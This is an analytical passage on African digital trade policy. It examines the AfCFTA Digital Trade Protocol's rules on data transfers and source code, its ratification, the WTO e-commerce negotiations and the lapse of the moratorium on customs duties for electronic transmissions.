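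Stuart's sequence would work better for data that does not identify people. Governments could first open transfers of stock levels, shipping records and machine readings, then add customer data once their privacy laws and regulators are ready. That would also respect Tempest's distinction between personal and business data. The Protocol does not impose Stuart's sequence, because it gives states the same five years to align their laws with both articles.

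Transfer rules would do little for people who are offline. When Stuart wrote, 37% of Africans were online, with 57% online in towns and 23% in rural areas. He accepts that the Protocol does not directly target this gap but thinks it could help narrow it. Price is a large part of the problem. In a ranking that Chivunga and Tempest cite, only 14 of 48 African countries had affordable mobile data, defined as a gigabyte costing less than 2% of monthly income.

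Stuart contacted two technology entrepreneurs for his briefing, and neither knew anything about the AfCFTA or the Protocol. Two people are too few to represent African business as a whole, but they worked in a sector that should be among the first to benefit.

### Secrecy and conflicting rules

In *Trade, secrecy and loss*, a presentation of work by the think tank Research ICT Africa, Makumbirofa argues that governments negotiated the Protocol in secret and left it legally incoherent. She wants open consultation on future AfCFTA protocols and wants African Union expert bodies to check the drafts. She doesn't say in the slides who was excluded from the talks. Even so, her complaint fits the earlier warning from Chivunga and Tempest, since heads of state adopted the Protocol less than a year and a half after that warning and left the data annex for later.

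Her argument about incoherence draws partly on the Malabo Convention, which has national data protection authorities authorise transfers of personal data abroad. The Protocol instead starts from a duty to allow transfers. A state could probably comply with both, because its authority may refuse a transfer if the refusal meets the conditions in Article 20. But another government could challenge requiring permission for every transfer as more than necessary, and a regulator with few staff may struggle to defend each refusal.

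She also objects to Article 24, which stops states from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. Her slides compare it with a draft from the WTO's e-commerce talks. She quotes a version of Article 24 that does not mention algorithms, but the adopted text does, so it is closer to the WTO draft than her comparison shows. Regulators may still demand code for a specific investigation, such as one into whether a lender's model treats applicants unfairly.

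Makumbirofa thinks the annexes could repair some of the damage. She warns that the AU Data Policy Framework may not achieve its development aims if the transfer annex does not deal properly with how companies use data. A paper from AfriSIG, a school on internet governance, also presents the annexes on transfers and source code as a way to reconcile the Protocol with the framework.

### Ratification

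The Protocol does not yet bind anyone. Under the AfCFTA Agreement, it takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country ratifies it. An undated note on the legal database GhaLII's copy of the African Union text lists the Protocol as not yet fully in force and its commencement date as unknown. The adoption of the annexes in 2025 completed the text, but the 22 ratifications are still required.

The Malabo Convention needed only 15 ratifications and took nine years to get them. The Protocol may move faster because it belongs to a trade agreement that most African states have already joined. Governments will have five years to align their national laws after the Protocol enters into force, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would have until January 2032.

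## Whether African states should join the WTO talks on digital trade

While African governments were negotiating the Protocol, they also had to decide how to approach two sets of talks at the WTO. The older is the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce, which began in 1998 and is open to all members. Under it, four WTO bodies study how existing agreements on goods, services, intellectual property and development apply to online trade, and report to the General Council. The programme has no mandate to write new rules.

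In December 2017, 71 WTO members that wanted new rules launched the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI) in Buenos Aires, and formal negotiations began in 2019. The JSI is plurilateral, so only some WTO members take part, and they can agree on a text without the others' consent. In June 2022 Tigere Pittet counted 86 participants, accounting for more than 90% of world trade. Only six of Africa's 43 WTO members were among them: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Nigeria.

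### Why most African states stayed out

The WTO normally decides by consensus, so even a small country can block a rule that would harm it. The African Group, made up of all 43 African members, argued that plurilateral talks remove this protection. South Africa, the JSI's most outspoken African critic, also questioned whether such talks and any resulting agreement are legal under WTO rules.

The critics had reason to worry because of what had happened in earlier trade talks. In the Tokyo Round in the 1970s, groups of countries signed codes that others declined to join. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, then made some of those codes binding on every member as part of a single package. African governments feared that the JSI would end the same way, with a finished text that they could only accept or reject.

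They also objected to the JSI's priorities. Its work seemed to be based on the assumption that participants already had the networks, laws and online shoppers that e-commerce needs, which many African countries lacked. Discussions under the Work Programme had covered infrastructure and connectivity, whereas the JSI emphasised the free flow of data and gave little attention to how control of data can let a few companies dominate a market. Rich countries wanted a separate deal on digital trade. African governments were wary of one while talks on agriculture, where rich countries were on the defensive, made no progress.

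The last obstacle was a shortage of staff. The JSI divided its work among ten small groups that met in parallel, but most African missions in Geneva are small, their officials also have duties outside the WTO, and they get less technical help from their capitals than richer countries' missions do. Tigere Pittet names only Nigeria and Cameroon as African participants that had made submissions, although she also cites one from Côte d'Ivoire.

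These are strong objections, but the Work Programme had produced no new rules in 24 years. That made it a poor alternative for governments that wanted new rules, though the same record was an advantage for those that preferred no rules to bad ones.

### The case for taking part

Tigere Pittet concluded in 2022 that African states should join the JSI anyway, either as active participants or as observers. She thought a quick return to talks among all members was unlikely, and expected the JSI to prepare African negotiators for the AfCFTA talks on e-commerce. In her July 2023 briefing, she warned that African countries risked becoming "rule takers" rather than "rule makers" if they did not join. As observers, they would have had little say, because non-participants could follow the talks but not make proposals.

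She supports her case with UNCTAD research, which she says found that developed countries' proposals could hold back digital industries in developing countries, impose high compliance costs and weaken governments' ability to regulate imports. She takes this as a reason to join the talks, but it is an equally good reason to stay out, because a plurilateral agreement binds only the states that accept it. Her argument therefore holds only if African participants could change the text, or if the rules would eventually affect states that stayed out.

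### What the JSI agreed and left out

The JSI published a nearly final text of its Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024. Nine of the 91 participants, including the US, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, withheld their support, according to *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (2025), a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank. The agreement covers electronic signatures and contracts, paperless customs, consumer protection and spam, among other things. Many of its articles only require governments to "endeavour" to do something.

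No article guarantees the free flow of data or bans compulsory local storage, although both subjects were on the agenda in 2022. The US withdrew its proposals on data in October 2023, and IISD reports that this led the group to drop the subject.

The full text is attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Article 16 requires each party to have a legal framework that protects the personal data of e-commerce users. Article 25 lets a party restrict data transfers to protect privacy, provided its law also includes a way to transfer data under generally applicable conditions. POPIA would probably meet this condition because it allows transfers under binding agreements and corporate rules.

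The Agreement therefore requires much less on data than the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol, which makes free transfer the default. Tigere Pittet had expected the WTO talks to strongly influence the African ones, but the two diverged on data flows. The African Union adopted its transfer rule four months after the US withdrew its proposals in Geneva. Data flows may come up again at the WTO, because Article 35 of the Agreement provides for a review within two years of its entry into force and allows further negotiations on outstanding issues.

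### How much influence participants had

The US changed the text on data more than any other country did, by withdrawing. Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, which each have a larger economy than any African participant, stayed in the talks but objected to the result. Brazil thought the provisions on help for developing countries were too weak, and Indonesia and Türkiye opposed a permanent ban on customs duties.

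Developing countries won some concessions. They can take up to seven years to apply any provision they choose, and nobody can bring a dispute against a least-developed country for its first seven years as a party. The promise of aid is weaker, since the text says only that support "should be provided". The published text does not show whether African negotiators won any of these terms.

Nine African states were taking part when the talks ended in December 2024. Only five of them signed the declaration of March 2026: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, The Gambia and Mauritius. Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Nigeria did not. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* also counts nine African participants, but it includes Brunei and omits Cabo Verde.

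The WTO's *Incorporation of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into Annex 4* (2024) had still listed Kenya among the parties. The four may have had domestic reasons for holding back, and they can still join. But they include all three African countries whose submissions Tigere Pittet mentions, so her best examples of active participants had not committed to the outcome.

South Africa had more effect from outside the talks. In February 2025, 71 participants asked the General Council to add the Agreement on Electronic Commerce to Annex 4, the list of WTO agreements that bind only the members that accept them. This requires consensus, so objections from South Africa and six other members blocked the request.

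The veto kept the Agreement out of the WTO's treaties, but on 28 March 2026, during the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the remaining participants announced that they would apply it among themselves in the meantime. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* counts 66 of them, and other sources count 67, apparently because they add the EU to its 27 member states. The Agreement takes effect after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so only 18 others are needed, and none of them has to come from the group's five African members.

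The e-commerce Agreement's WTO status remains in dispute. At the General Council in July 2026, the US and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the arrangement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan objected to using the WTO's director-general and secretariat for a deal that the full membership had not approved, but had no problem with the Agreement's substance.

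African states may have a better reason to join now than they had in 2022. Once the Agreement is in force, its committee can adopt amendments only by consensus among the parties, so Mauritius alone could block a new article on data flows. An amendment that changes the parties' rights or obligations would also bind only those that accept it, and a party can leave on 60 days' notice. Other governments could still get around a veto by negotiating separately, as the JSI's founders did.

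### A common position and principles first

In her 2023 briefing, Tigere Pittet asked African Union members to adopt a new common position on the e-commerce negotiations. Much like Hofmeyr and colleagues, she thinks unevenly developed countries have the most bargaining power when they act together. But Kenya and Nigeria were negotiating in a forum whose legality South Africa disputed. Tigere Pittet called it short-sighted not to participate fully, so her common position would have required South Africa to give way.

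She also recommended that African governments agree on principles for e-commerce before negotiating binding continental rules. Some states had no e-commerce policy yet, and guidelines would have let each move at its own pace. The advice came late, because negotiators were already aiming to finish the AfCFTA protocol that month. The African Union adopted the protocol seven months later, in February 2024.

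The African Union had arguably done what she asked on data with its non-binding Data Policy Framework of 2022, and the Protocol gives governments five years to adjust. Her caution still looks justified, because heads of state adopted the Protocol a year before they adopted its annex on data transfers, so governments could not know how much freedom they would keep to restrict those transfers.

### Customs duties and lost revenue

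A customs officer can charge duty on a box of imported DVDs but not, in practice, on the same films when people stream them. In 1998 WTO members agreed to continue "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", and they renewed this moratorium for most of the next 28 years. They never defined "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries held that the moratorium covered only the signal, which left them free to charge duty on the film, while others said it covered the film too. According to another IISD report, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), no member could enforce the moratorium through WTO dispute settlement.

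Several African governments questioned the moratorium because they expected to lose tariff revenue, as UNCTAD studies from 2017 and 2019 suggested. Tigere Pittet writes that the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and others "refuted" these studies, and that countries gain more from the moratorium than they lose in duties. But a few lines later she calls the data conflicting and advises governments to investigate further.

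"Refuted" is too strong, because the rival results rest on different assumptions. According to Jose, only a small part of the claimed loss is duty that governments used to collect on goods such as printed books. The larger part is money they might collect from digital services if they could tax them at the border. Critics of the estimates expect little revenue from such duties and count their wider costs, including higher prices for businesses that buy software or other digital services. Tigere Pittet gives no revenue figures for any African country, so a finance minister cannot use her briefing to judge which side is right about their own budget.

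Value-added tax (VAT) is the obvious alternative to customs duties. Governments can charge it on both foreign and domestic services, and the moratorium did not prevent this. Jose reports that many developing countries have weak tax systems and would prefer customs duties. But customs officials would have to establish where a download came from, what it was worth and when it entered the country, which seems no easier than collecting VAT.

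South Africa makes a better argument for duties, which is that new digital companies need protection from established foreign competitors while they grow. VAT cannot provide this protection because local companies pay it too. The argument is strongest for countries with large markets, because a protected company needs enough customers at home to become competitive.

### The end of the moratorium

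In 2024 ministers set the moratorium to expire at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Before the Yaoundé conference, the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group proposed extending it until the following conference, while the US wanted to make it permanent. By the end of the conference, the US was asking for an extension through 2030, and Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. They did not agree, and the moratorium lapsed.

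The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. Jose's more balanced account describes two sides with different ideas of a compromise. South Africa had threatened to block a renewal of the moratorium in 2022, but this time it stopped insisting that the moratorium expire, so African opposition did not end it.

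No WTO member charged such duties while the moratorium was in force, and Jose does not expect many to start soon, given the practical difficulties. By May 2026, 23 members had promised not to charge one another these duties. Members were still discussing a wider renewal in July.

### Duties on services from outside Africa

In December 2024, while the moratorium was still in force, Stuart objected to what he saw as a plan in the Digital Trade Protocol to charge duties on digital services from outside Africa. He thought this would break with a global consensus and cost African businesses more than it gained, partly because they depend on foreign cloud providers. If the duties covered cloud services, the South African lender would pay more to train its credit model abroad.

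Article 6 of the African Union Protocol bans customs duties on digital products that originate in other parties and meet the Protocol's rules of origin. The Protocol does not require governments to charge duties on anything else.

Stuart is still right about the direction. Article 5 links the rules of origin to the promotion of African firms and platforms, and duty-free treatment helps those firms only if foreign competitors pay duty. The preference was worth nothing while nobody charged duties. Now that the moratorium is gone, a government could give it value by charging duty on products from outside Africa.

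It is less clear whether cloud services would count as digital products. The Protocol defines a digital product as text, video, sound or anything else "digitally encoded" that is made for sale and can be sent electronically. A film clearly qualifies, but rented computing time might not. Stuart also criticises the annex on digital products for not properly including services, so African cloud providers cannot be sure of duty-free treatment within the continent.

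States that join the WTO group will be less able to favour African products. Article 11 of the group's Agreement bans duties on transmissions between the parties, including their content, and provides for a review in the fifth year. If Mauritius becomes a party, it could still favour African films by charging duty on American ones, because the US is outside the group, but it could not charge duty on European or Chinese ones. An American company that sells through an Irish subsidiary would probably avoid the duty too.

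Staying out may not preserve this freedom for long. The US has used the threat of higher tariffs on other goods to seek digital trade commitments from nine trading partners, according to an analysis that Jose cites. Several of the resulting deals permanently ban duties on electronic transmissions, and some of the commitments concern data flows. Such deals are the other way that states can become subject to rules they did not help write, and they support Tigere Pittet's warning better than the JSI does. But taking part in the JSI did not protect Indonesia, which opposed the permanent ban there. Indonesia had created a zero-duty customs category for software and other digital goods, and it agreed to abolish that category in its deal with the US.
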